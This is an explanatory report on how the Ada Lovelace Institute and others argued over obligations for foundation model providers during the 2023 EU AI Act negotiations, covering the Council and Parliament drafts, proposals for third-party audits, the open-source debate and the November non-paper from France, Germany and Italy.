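# The Ada Lovelace Institute and obligations for foundation models in the EU AI Act negotiations

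## What was being negotiated in 2023, and why were foundation models in dispute?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU's institutions negotiated its final text in the second half of 2023. The hardest part of the negotiations concerned foundation models, which are AI models trained on broad data. Companies can adapt these models to many tasks and build them into many products. Examples include the GPT models behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. The Commission's proposal had no rules specifically for foundation models. By mid-2023 the member states' governments and the European Parliament had each drafted some, and the two drafts had the same purpose but differed in most other ways.

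The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute on data and AI with offices in London and Brussels, was among the organisations that tried to shape those rules. The Nuffield Foundation, an independent charitable trust, launched it in 2018 with £5 million and funds it. The founding partners included the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, the trade association of Britain's technology companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Our funders* lists additional money from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, Luminate and the Health Foundation, and the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Connor Dunlop from the Ada Lovelace Institute* refers to the Institute as one of that fund's grantees. Its Brussels office works on EU rules for data, platforms and AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Ada in Europe* dates the Institute's first call for regulating foundation models to early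 2022, well before most legislators had heard of them. Its spokespeople on the Act were Connor Dunlop, its European Public Policy Lead, and Michael Birtwistle, its Associate Director for law and policy. Dunlop worked from Brussels and had led a team's work on the same law in an earlier job in EU public affairs. Birtwistle came from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body.

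### How a proposal becomes an EU law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft of a law. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, must then agree on identical wording. Each settles its own version first. The Council's version is called a "general approach", and the Parliament's is a long list of amendments to the Commission's text. Negotiators from all three institutions then meet in closed sessions called trilogues to bargain over a single text. Policy advisers work on the technical wording between sessions, as Dunlop explained to Hendrix (2023) in *The EU AI Act Enters Final Negotiations*. Parliament and Council must still vote on the result.

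The drafts that go into a trilogue matter because they show what each side has a mandate to ask for and what it would have to give up.

### A law built around uses

EU product-safety law sets requirements that a toy or a lift must meet before anyone may sell it. The Commission applied the same method to AI. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the Act essentially product-safety legislation, with requirements that grow stricter as the risk rises. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe the four resulting categories. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring. Most of the obligations apply to high-risk systems. Limited-risk systems have some transparency duties, and everything else has none.

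The Act categorises an AI system mainly by its intended purpose, defined as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of that use. Software for ranking job applicants, for example, is high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Before selling it, a company must check the training data, write technical documentation, provide for human oversight and assess the system against the legal requirements.

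A large language model can rank job applicants, draft a poem or summarise a contract, whether or not the company that trained it had any of these uses in mind. Gstrein and colleagues note that such a system is hard to place in any of the four categories because, by definition, it has no specific purpose to classify it by. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* asks who should be responsible for due diligence when somebody uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk application.

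According to Dunlop's account to Hendrix, Commission officials responded that they had known about these systems all along and expected the law to apply when someone put one to a high-risk use. A recruitment firm that built its ranking tool on a language model would then have all the high-risk duties, while the company that trained the model would have none. Those duties include vouching for the quality of the training data, but the recruitment firm may have access to neither the data nor the model. Dunlop thought full compliance "arguably impossible" for a small company in that position.

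### Provider, deployer, model, system

The dispute was largely about which companies in the AI supply chain should carry which duties. The supply chain, which EU documents call the value chain, consists of all the companies whose work together produces an AI system, from data suppliers to deployers. The drafts name several roles within it. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether paid or free. A downstream provider builds its own system on another provider's model, as the recruitment-software firm in the example does. A deployer uses a system in its own work, as an employer who buys that software would. The job applicants have none of these roles.

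The Commission and the Council wrote "user" where the Parliament wrote "deployer". "User" was misleading because it meant the organisation in charge of the system, not the person typing into it. The adopted Act uses "deployer".

Many companies use a foundation model through an API, an interface that gives customers access to the model while it stays on its provider's servers. The law firm Sidley concluded in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) that a company selling API access and a second company building applications on it would probably both count as providers under the Parliament's text.

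The terms for the technology changed during the negotiations. The Parliament adopted "foundation model", a term coined by researchers at Stanford University, while the Council used "general purpose AI system". A model is distinct from a system. GPT-4 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that packages a model for people to use. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed in *Foundation models in the public sector* (2023) that people used the terms interchangeably. The adopted Act dropped "foundation model" in favour of "general-purpose AI model", or GPAI model, which covers roughly the same thing. It separately defines general-purpose AI systems as systems based on such models.

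### The Council's text: duties to follow later

The Council worked on the proposal from the spring of 2021 under four successive presidencies. The presidency passes from one member state to the next every six months, and the country holding it drafts the compromises. Requirements for general-purpose AI entered the text under the French presidency in the first half of 2022, although France was later among the governments that resisted binding rules for foundation models in late 2023. Under the Czech presidency, national ambassadors backed the text unanimously on 18 November 2022, and ministers adopted it as the general approach on 6 December. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which drew wide attention to general-purpose AI, on 30 November, after the ambassadors had agreed on the wording.

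The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) adds a Title IA on general-purpose AI systems, which their providers intend to perform generally applicable functions, such as image or speech recognition, in many contexts. Article 4b would extend certain requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems that might be used as high-risk systems or as components of them. These requirements would apply only after the Commission had consulted, carried out a detailed impact assessment, and adopted an implementing act specifying how each requirement should work for this technology. Implementing acts are secondary legislation over which member states have a say. Further implementing acts could specify what information general-purpose providers must give to downstream companies.

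Adopting the law would therefore only have started a procedure for deciding what OpenAI or Google had to do. According to the Council's summary, the member states would "keep the final say" in that procedure.

Article 4c exempted a provider from Article 4b if it explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions for use or in the information accompanying the system. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it would not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that customers might misuse the system. A provider that detected or heard of such misuse had to take proportionate measures against it. The scope of the exemption depends on how strictly one reads these conditions. On a strict reading, the provider of a chatbot with millions of users could never qualify, because it always has reason to expect that somebody will use it to sift job applications. But the provider would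 make that judgment itself and could easily add an exclusion to its terms of use, so it had an incentive to do so and leave it to a regulator to show bad faith later.

Industry groups disliked even this version. BusinessEurope, the European employers' confederation, objected on 30 November 2022 that broad regulation of general-purpose systems "defies the logic of the risk-based approach" and would cut Europe off from systems that use them in high-risk areas. The German digital association Bitkom made the same complaint in its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022) and asked instead for guaranteed cooperation along the value chain, so that the final provider could get what it needed to comply.

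The objection is sound as a reading of the Commission's design, because if risk comes from use, a model that nobody has yet used has no risk level. Dunlop also granted in the Hendrix interview that risk comes in part from the area of deployment. But the objection does not address a flaw that arises in training, passes into every product built on the model, and cannot be fixed by anyone downstream. Cooperation between companies helps with such a flaw only if the model's provider has looked for it.

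### The Parliament's text: duties in the law itself

The Parliament was slower, so ChatGPT was already widely used when it settled its position. The service had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The two lead committees, on the internal market and on civil liberties, agreed their text on 11 May 2023, with Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache as the members in charge. Pinsent Masons' *MEPs' EU AI Act proposals focus on 'foundation models'* reported that the committees justified new rules for foundation models by the models' "growing importance to many downstream applications and systems". The full Parliament adopted the position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the record in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

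The Commission's fourth recital (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles) said that AI may cause harm depending on its "specific application and use". The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) added "as well as the level of technological development", a small edit that shows a shift towards the view that risk could come from the technology itself as well as from its use.

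The Parliament defined a foundation model as an AI model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The new Article 28b, in the text of the European Parliament, obliged the provider of any such model to comply before making it available, whether it sold the model alone, embedded it in a product, offered it as a service or released it under an open-source licence. There was no threshold of size or computing power. The provider had to:

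- (a) show, through design, testing and analysis, that it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not remove;
- (b) use only datasets under appropriate data governance, with checks on the suitability of sources and on possible bias;
- (c) design the model for appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout its life, and test it extensively during development;
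- (d) apply standards for reducing energy use, resource use and waste, and make consumption measurable;
- (e) write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions, so that downstream providers could meet their own obligations;
- (f) set up a quality management system to ensure and document compliance;
- (g) register the model in an EU database.

It also had to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years.

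Providers of models used for generative AI, meaning systems intended to produce text, images, audio or video, had three more duties. They had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system, build in adequate safeguards against output that breaks EU law, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their use of copyrighted training data. Inside Privacy (2023), a blog of the law firm Covington, called the foundation-model duties perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts.

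To register a foundation model, the provider had to submit the detailed information listed in Section C of Annex VIII. This included the provider's identity, the model's trade name, its data sources, its capabilities and limitations, and the foreseeable risks, with the measures taken against them and an explanation for any risk left unmitigated. The provider also had to report the computing power and training time, the model's performance on benchmarks, the results of internal and external testing, and the member states where the model was on the market.

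Other amendments dealt with relations between companies. Foundation model providers had to supply documentation, technical access or other assistance to downstream providers that built their models directly into high-risk systems. A new Article 28a made unfair contract terms unenforceable when a larger supplier had imposed them on a small company or start-up. The Parliament thus made the "cooperation in the value chain" that Bitkom favoured a legal requirement, while also imposing duties that Bitkom opposed.

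Article 28b was softer than its list of obligations makes it look, although Dunlop thought the Parliament had done "a stellar job". Much of it depends on the word "appropriate", which would have to be defined by technical standards that nobody had yet written. The article mentions independent experts only as an example of a suitable method, so a provider could run its own checks and still comply. Foundation models were also not high-risk by default, as Sidley pointed out, so the Act's heaviest requirements would apply to them only in particular uses.

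### Two mandates

The Council's presidency later compared the drafts for national delegations in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023). It found that they dealt with different parts of the value chain and seemed to respond to the same concerns. This understated how much they differed in what they required of developers. Under the Council's text, a developer could wait for an implementing act and might exempt itself through its instructions for use. The Parliament's text set out duties in the law itself, which a developer had to meet before release, regardless of what its customers later did.

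The trilogues opened in June 2023, and negotiators worked from both texts. They hoped to finish by the end of the year, before the 2024 European elections.

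## What did the Institute recommend, and on what grounds?

The Institute wanted the law to put duties on every foundation model provider, and it wanted an outside body to check each model before release. It developed its argument, which starts from the supply chain, during 2023 in a blog post, an expert paper and a briefing for the trilogue negotiators.

### Why the duties should reach the model's provider

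OpenAI reported that tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3, one of its earlier language models, and that more than 600 apps with over 100 intended purposes ran on it. Küspert, Moës and Dunlop (2023) used these figures in *The value chain of general-purpose AI* to show how many products can depend on one model.

If the training data lead a foundation model to rate women's job applications lower than men's, every recruitment tool built on the model starts with the same bias, and the maker of each tool has to discover it separately. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, described the provider as a potential single point of failure for all downstream users. New faults can also appear after release. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, warned in 2023 that products tuned to one version of an OpenAI model could suddenly break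 when OpenAI changed it.

Downstream companies often cannot repair such a flaw, because they lack the training data and the provider decides how far an API customer may test or retrain the model. They also have little bargaining power. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) pointed out that AI services come with standard-form contracts, at least for smaller clients, and that a company may know little about actors even one or two steps away in the chain.

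Contracts are the obvious alternative to regulation, but they depend on bargaining power. If a recruitment firm could insist that a provider test its model for bias and fix any problems, there would be less need for regulation. Brown expected small firms to have a weak bargaining position, as they already did with cloud computing, and warned that leaving foundation models out of the law could encourage providers to push the obligations onto their customers.

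How much a provider can do about a flaw depends on how it releases the model. With an API, the provider can set conditions of access, log how customers use the model, respond to misuse and keep improving it. With an open-source release, anyone can download the model, and the provider loses control over what happens next. Downstream developers can then examine and alter the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, if they have the computing power to run it. Küspert and colleagues did not think either route was clearly better, because APIs allow more guardrails but concentrate control in the most powerful companies, while open release spreads control more widely but had already led to sexist and racist outputs and to lawsuits over copyrighted images.

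They concluded that requirements for design, quality and reliability should be the same for both routes, and only the methods of compliance and enforcement should vary. They argued that different requirements would distort the market, and that business models were changing too fast for the law to keep up. The three wrote in their own names, not for their organisations, but the Institute took the same position in its briefing. Brown tied responsibility more closely to control, arguing that the more closed the release, the more responsibility the developer should carry.

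### Brown's division of duties

Brown's paper is an expert explainer, not a set of amendments to the AI Act. Brown wrote it from "a UK-centred regulatory perspective", on the basis of a rapid literature review, and British research funders and a government department supported the original work. It offers regulators four principles for dividing responsibility:

- transparency: what information each company can supply so that others can find and deal with risks;
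- incentivisation: who has the best incentive to deal with a risk, and how regulators can create that incentive at low cost;
- efficacy: who is best placed to deal with it;
- accountability: what contracts can settle between companies, and what they cannot.

Brown applied them to recruitment software. The foundation model's provider should test the model for bias and performance, because only the provider has the necessary access. It should then pass on the results in a model card, a standard document describing a model and its data. The software company should run similar tests as it refines the tool for particular employers. Brown also cited a letter from European civil-society groups, who thought downstream companies were best placed to arrange human oversight and test for a specific use because they are closer to the people affected.

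Brown acknowledged limits to this argument for sharing duties along the chain. Providers cannot foresee every use, and their controls would stop only part of the misuse, as content moderation does on social media. Publishing information about a model does not make anyone act on it, so the law also needs penalties.

### What the Institute endorsed

In the autumn, the Institute turned the argument into requests to the negotiators in its briefing *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), which is dated September in its text and October on its cover. The Parliament had already adopted some of what the Institute requested.

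The Institute's main recommendation was to adopt Article 28b, the Parliament's list of duties for foundation model providers, "in full" and as a minimum. It also backed the Parliament's decision to apply those duties to open-source models. It asked negotiators to reject Article 4c of the Council's text, which had no counterpart in the Parliament's, because it would let a provider use a standard disclaimer to pass all responsibility to companies that lacked the means to meet it.

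The Institute also agreed with the Parliament that there should be a central AI Office to coordinate cross-border cases, carry out inspections, watch for new developments and issue guidance. It based this on experience with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which national authorities enforce and which had at times produced uneven protection. The Institute cited an assessment that, of the EU's five most populous countries, only Spain seemed well prepared to enforce the AI Act.

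### What the Institute added

The Institute supported its demands by comparing foundation models to Class III medical devices, the highest-risk class in US regulation, which includes pacemakers. It argued that both are novel, complex and partly experimental, and that both can do severe harm. It concluded that regulators should require developers to supply similar evidence of safety before sale. The Institute cited its own study of oversight by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but it had not yet published the study, so negotiators could not check the details.

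The comparison with a pacemaker is weaker in one respect, because a pacemaker can be tested against a single purpose and the Institute's whole case was that a foundation model cannot. A regulator can still review evidence before a foundation model is sold, as it does for a pacemaker, and learn from each review.

**Notice of training.** The Parliament's text required disclosures only when a provider registered its model. The Institute wanted providers to notify the AI Office or a national regulator when they began a large training run, and to disclose computing power and evaluations of the model's capabilities. It did not define a large run. It also wanted regulators and vetted researchers to get early access. Notification would let a regulator learn of a more capable model well before the public could use it. The Institute mentioned civil aviation and the life sciences as fields that already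 had mandatory disclosure.

The Institute's biggest addition was third-party conformity assessment, since the Parliament's text let providers run their own checks. The Institute wanted every foundation model to pass a check by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products under EU law. The body would assess the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, with support from accredited auditors who had full access to the API and the data. A single check of the model would also make compliance easier for the thousands of companies building on it.

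The Ada Lovelace Institute stated that self-assessment and audits by a contractor had "consistently been proven" to be worse than accredited third-party or government audits, and cited two publications as evidence. Nopmanee Tepalagul and Ling Lin reviewed research on the independence of financial auditors, who work to accounting standards of a kind that AI did not have. Victor Bennett and colleagues studied vehicle emissions tests and found that inspection stations facing more competition were more lenient. Those stations were separate businesses from the car owners they served, so the finding counts against third-party inspection as much as it supports it. Under EU product law a manufacturer normally chooses and pays its notified body, and the Institute did not propose to change that.

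Under **structured access**, providers would release the model in stages after the assessment, with limits on how others could use, modify or copy it. Regulators could postpone or block the full release if serious problems appeared. The Institute contrasted this with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had opened to the public while still describing it as a test version. It also cited the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who had argued for slower adoption of a technology whose harms may be irreversible. The Institute called for structured access as a temporary measure, at least until regulators better understood how the models behaved among people.

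The Institute recommended requiring providers that offered a model through an API to give users an easy way to report serious risks. Providers would then have to correct the problem where they could and notify the authority where they could not. This duty fits API providers because they still control the model. Every product would also have to identify the foundation model it uses, so that the authorities and people harmed by the product could trace the fault to its source.

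**Vetted researchers and safe harbour.** The Institute thought one check before sale was not enough, citing Volkswagen, whose cars had passed emissions tests by cheating. It wanted providers and deployers to give vetted outside researchers access, as the Digital Services Act already required of very large online platforms. They would look for weaknesses that a company's own staff had less reason to find. A "safe harbour" rule would protect researchers acting in good faith from legal liability or retaliation, since testing a model can breach its terms of service.

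The Institute recommended letting the AI Office add obligations for unusually capable or strategically important models and grant partial exemptions to models of public benefit. It listed possible measures of importance, including training cost, computing power, capabilities, the number of business customers, a threshold of 45 million users, and the number of high-risk systems built on the model. It did not choose among them, but asked for a yearly review of any threshold.

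The Parliament proposed the AI Office, and the Institute added that developers above a certain size should pay a fee to help fund it. The European Medicines Agency gets 80% of its funding from the companies it regulates, and Dunlop told Hendrix that the largest online platforms already paid fees towards their own supervision. The briefing noted that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and suggested that an EU agency for AI should have well beyond that.

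### Should open-source models be exempt?

The Institute thought people were wrongly applying their idea of open-source software to AI. Few organisations can pay for the data and computing power that a large model needs, and some of those that release open models do so for business reasons. Drawing on a 2023 paper by David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker, the Institute gave the example of Google, which had made its Android operating system open source to control a platform. Dunlop made much the same point to Hendrix about Meta's language model Llama 2. A blanket exemption would free such companies from the duties, while smaller firms would build products on models that nobody had been required to check. The Institute preferred to cover all models and let the AI Office exempt those made for public benefit, such as models built for governments or by open-source collectives.

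Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, objected in *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models* that Article 28b treated a hobbyist's small improvement to an existing model the same as a powerful new model. The hobbyist may have no access to the original training data and so could not meet the duties on datasets. The company proposed applying the article only to models intended for high-risk systems, and requiring makers of such systems to use a compliant model.

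That requirement would give providers a commercial reason to comply. But open models released for other purposes would be subject to at most "best efforts" principles, however many people used them. The duty would also depend on the provider's intentions, as under Article 4c, although Stability AI wanted regulators to infer intent from the circumstances of the release.

The code-hosting company GitHub complained in *How to get AI regulation right for open source* that the Act might regulate open projects as if they were commercial products. *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a joint paper by GitHub, Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and three other organisations, gives the details. A volunteer project has no staff to run a quality management system, outside auditors are expensive, and nobody in a loose group of contributors is obviously responsible for keeping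 documents for ten years. EleutherAI had itself been such a group for almost three years before it became a legal entity.

These organisations were closer to the Institute than the public argument suggested. Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023) shows that the coalition accepted risk assessment, data governance and documentation for every foundation model on the market or in service, and did not seek a full exemption. It wanted to limit the remaining duties to models in commercial use or above a threshold set by the AI Office. The main disagreement was over which duties would apply at the start. The Institute's plan would give a volunteer group all the duties until the AI Office, which did not yet exist, excused it from some, while the coalition's plan would start it with the lighter set.

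The Institute's position is convincing for Meta but much less so for EleutherAI. The Institute meant its exemption for groups like EleutherAI, but it proposed no procedure or deadline for granting one, and a project without lawyers would struggle to wait for a decision. Structured access adds to the conflict, because a volunteer project that publishes its model cannot release it in stages to selected users. The coalition could also show that openness helps outside scrutiny. A journalist who found that the portrait app Lensa sexualised images of women could trace the problem to specific pictures because the training dataset was public.

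Brown had already doubted that legal limits on open release would work. Without an international agreement, Brown argued, developers elsewhere would keep publishing models, and the limits would slow research, including safety research. Brown compared them to the failed US and allied attempts to restrict the spread of encryption in the 1980s and 1990s. In a briefing three months later, the Institute argued that a period of closed release lets a regulator observe the risks before anyone can copy the model. This answers Brown only in part, because it holds for models whose providers obey EU law, and the briefing did not address models that are published outside the EU and downloaded by Europeans.

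### Who would have carried out the audits?

A pre-market audit needs qualified auditors and standards to judge against, but in 2023 there were few such auditors and hardly any standards for foundation models. Dunlop told Hendrix that AI companies themselves kept saying there was no good science of measurement for their models.

The Ada Lovelace Institute conceded that an auditing profession would take time to develop, but said that other industries had developed one, including cybersecurity, car making and financial services. Several organisations already offered audits, including Eticas AI and Apollo Research. Regulators that lacked expertise could bring in independent experts, and both would learn from the work, as the FDA had. To fill the gap in standards, the Institute wanted an EU Benchmarking Institute, partly funded by large developers, to create tests and thresholds for safe models.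 A committee of the Parliament had first suggested such a body, but the Parliament's final position gave the AI Office the more modest task of working with measurement authorities.

The Institute drew evidence from civil aviation, where the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008 while traffic grew by 5% a year. It attributed this to a system in which the industry recorded incidents and shared ways of preventing them. The example is good evidence for incident reporting, but it has little bearing on whether there would be enough auditors, because aviation already had established regulators and technical standards in 1998.

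A better argument for starting before the profession is ready is that few companies will train auditors for a service no law requires, and auditors cannot develop methods for models they are not allowed to examine. Hartmann and colleagues later argued similarly in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) that, at least for high-risk systems, rules providing for data access and third-party audits would help an audit ecosystem grow.

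Still, the first audits would have been limited. Without an agreed measure of a model's safety, a notified body in 2023 could have certified little more than that a company had a quality management system and complete documentation. The Institute set no transition period for auditors to catch up, so notified bodies would have had to either hold models back until proper tests existed or approve them largely on their paperwork.

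## What did France, Germany and Italy propose, and how was it answered?

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed to leave foundation models out of the Act's binding rules. Developers would follow codes of conduct instead and face no penalties at first. The proposal came less than three weeks before the last scheduled trilogue and put the whole law at risk. The Parliament, many researchers and part of European industry opposed it, and the December agreement kept binding duties for these models.

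### The Spanish compromise and the breakdown of talks

Spain held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023 and negotiated for the member states. After the fourth trilogue, on 24 October, a compromise on foundation models seemed close. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes it as a tiered approach in which every provider would have some duties and providers of the most powerful models would have more. The Parliament was thus ready to give up the single list of duties in Article 28b, which the Institute had just asked negotiators to treat as a minimum.

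The presidency presented a draft on 5 November that would require every provider to document what its model could and could not do and to show that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits. Two days later the presidency proposed that the Commission alone should investigate and enforce some of these duties, with the power to demand access to a model, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). Negotiators still disagreed about how to define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while the Parliament wanted them in the Act itself.

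At a meeting of the Council's working party on telecommunications on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models. According to Taylor Wessing's chronology, the Parliament's representatives walked out of that meeting two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, was among those who left, but said the walkout happened on the Friday, which was 10 November. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Zenner recalled giving the law "maybe 0% or 10% chance" that day.

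### The joint non-paper

The three governments circulated their joint non-paper, an informal statement of position, on Saturday 18 November. Euractiv published *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) the next day.

In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), Italy, France and Germany supported the Act as a whole. They argued that it "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", because the risks lie in how people apply AI. The law could therefore cover general-purpose AI systems but should not set rules for the models inside them. In *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (2023), Meyer gave the example of OpenAI, whose ChatGPT would fall under the law while GPT-4 would not.

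For foundation models, the governments rejected "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The codes could follow principles the G7 had agreed in its Hiroshima process. Developers would have to produce a model card for each foundation model, describing how it worked, what it could do and its limits, in line with their existing best practice. The governments suggested that a card could include, for example, the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

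An AI governance body could write guidelines and check how developers applied the cards. Companies could report breaches of the code to this body, which should make suspected breaches public. Sanctions would not apply at first, while the authorities observed for a set period. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and did not correct the problem, the EU could create a system of sanctions after a further analysis and impact assessment.

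Parts of the three governments' proposal were close to what the Institute's side wanted. Brown had also recommended model cards, and their worry about untested norms was reasonable because technical standards were in short supply. But the governments rejected the two-tier approach in a single sentence, without giving a reason.

### The innovation argument and the companies behind it

Ministers defended the proposal as a way to keep Europe competitive. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications and not technology "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide" (Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). Briganti (2024) reported for the news agency ANSA that the French government did not want Europe to fall behind as it had with the internet and social platforms.

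The two start-ups with most at stake, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, were developing foundation models and feared that strict rules would handicap them against American and Chinese competitors. Aleph Alpha had recently secured a funding commitment of $500 million, and its backers included SAP and Bosch. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and an ally of President Macron, led the company's lobbying. He had been France's digital minister until 2022. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, publicly objected to a former minister lobbying on the same subject. Taylor Wessing attributed the three governments' change of position to pressure from their domestic AI companies, while Meyer called such motives likely.

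The innovation argument is hard to reconcile with the rejection of two tiers. Under the Spanish draft, the heavier duties would have applied mainly to the leading companies, most of them American. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, favoured tiers because they would let competitors to the big companies emerge "without onerous restrictions". But a start-up that aims to catch up with OpenAI has to expect its own models to reach the upper tier, so Mistral and Aleph Alpha had reason to oppose the heavier duties even though these would not have applied to them at first.

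Established industry associations mostly wanted lighter rules as well. Foundation model developers in DigitalEurope, a technology trade association, argued against two tiers. European industry players signed a joint letter, *Europe needs proportionate regulation to be a leader in AI research*, asking to limit regulation to general-purpose systems deployed in high-risk applications. They called compulsory external testing before and after marketing, regardless of risk, "impractical and ineffective". This came close to directly rejecting the Institute's demand for a third-party check of every model, although the letter did not mention the Institute. On 27 November six more organisations, including the software association BSA and the computer industry association CCIA, asked for "a process of co-regulation" and opposed new copyright requirements for training data. Europe's creative industries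 lobbied on the other side, largely because they wanted to know what material developers had used for training.

### The replies

Critics most often objected that the plan would shift compliance costs to the companies least able to bear them. Jascha Bareis wrote in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that it moved all compliance and liability costs from the biggest AI companies to thousands of small businesses, public agencies and other downstream users. In a 1 December post, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM) called placing all burdens on application developers "myopic", because providers often have the bargaining power to dictate contracts.

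The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, called for requirements on foundation models. AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023) puts the alliance's membership at 45,000 businesses. This weakens the governments' claim to be sparing companies an administrative burden, since the downstream companies that would have to build on the models wanted the law to cover the providers.

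Another objection was that nobody outside the companies would check anything. In Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023), Paul Keller and Zuzanna Warso called "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron. They pointed to social networks, which the EU had regulated only after the technology had developed out of society's sight for a decade. Open Future had helped write the open-source coalition's paper that summer, so its support for binding duties on every model also undercut the idea that the open-source movement wanted none. Stanford CRFM cited its Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in October 2023, as evidence that developers disclosed too little. If existing best practice produced so little disclosure, a model card based on it would not have improved matters much.

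Bareis went further and wrote that the plan had no external check and no mechanism for sanctions. That is slightly unfair to the three governments, whose plan included a body that might check the model cards and a possible route to penalties. But the body would have checked the developer's description of the model, with no stated power to examine the model itself. A company could also have broken the code repeatedly before the EU began to design a penalty.

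Others objected on principle. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that exempting foundation models "goes completely against the European values of protecting the public". On 27 November, Agnès Callamard, Secretary General of Amnesty International, urged the three governments to stop delaying the negotiations, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The campaign group Control AI published a YouGov poll of 1,000 people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Davies reported in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* that more than two-thirds supported regulating foundation models and more than 80% wanted the companies that create AI models to be liable for damage. Control AI had taken a side in the dispute, and few respondents are likely to have known what a foundation model was, so the poll is better evidence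 of a general wish for accountability than of support for a particular text.

Stanford CRFM also tried to test the complaint about costs. It proposed its own two-tier scheme and roughly estimated the cost of each disclosure it wanted from all providers. It judged that most of them, such as the computing power used or the list of permitted uses, had "minimal cost" because developers already had the information. Describing data sources and risks would cost somewhat more. The estimates left out legal staff, and Stanford CRFM could not confidently price the upper tier, which included external audits. It challenged developers who complained about costs to say which items were especially onerous.

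### The Institute in November and December

The Institute published its trilogue briefing, and Dunlop discussed it with Hendrix, well before the three governments circulated their paper, so neither the briefing nor the discussion can be a reply to that paper. Stanford CRFM listed the Institute among civil-society groups that "firmly argued for requirements on foundation models", and the briefing alone would justify that description.

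No public statement or press quotation from the Institute about the joint non-paper is readily available from those weeks. It is also unclear whether the Institute signed a late-November open letter from researchers, think tanks and civil-society organisations supporting the Spanish approach. *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* (Open Markets Institute, 2023) confirms that Open Markets signed the letter but does not list the other signatories.

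Dunlop told the European AI & Society Fund that the Institute's work on the last round of talks had been "all consuming" and had pushed wider research aside. This suggests that most of the effort went into direct contact with negotiators, but Dunlop did not say whom the Institute met or what it asked for. The Institute came closest to answering the three governments' idea in the same interview, which took place after the deal. Dunlop doubted that an industry-led voluntary code could hold companies to account, arguing that companies put corporate incentives above safety at critical moments unless strong regulation stops them.

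### From the Commission's text to the December agreement

The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November, one day after the joint non-paper. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and adopted the three governments' idea of model cards, but made documentation a legal duty. It also kept two tiers, with additional monitoring for providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission proposed to identify these models at first by the computing power used to train them. Codes of practice would give guidance on compliance. The text did not mention sanctions.

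The Parliament's side reacted angrily. An unnamed Parliament official told Euractiv that the three governments' paper was "a declaration of war". Voss said that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which was what the Parliament was asking for anyway. At a technical meeting on 27 November, the Parliament's negotiators accepted the idea of a code, provided the law also contained basic duties for all models and binding rules on testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact for those with systemic risk. The Spanish presidency answered that it did not intend to go beyond codes.

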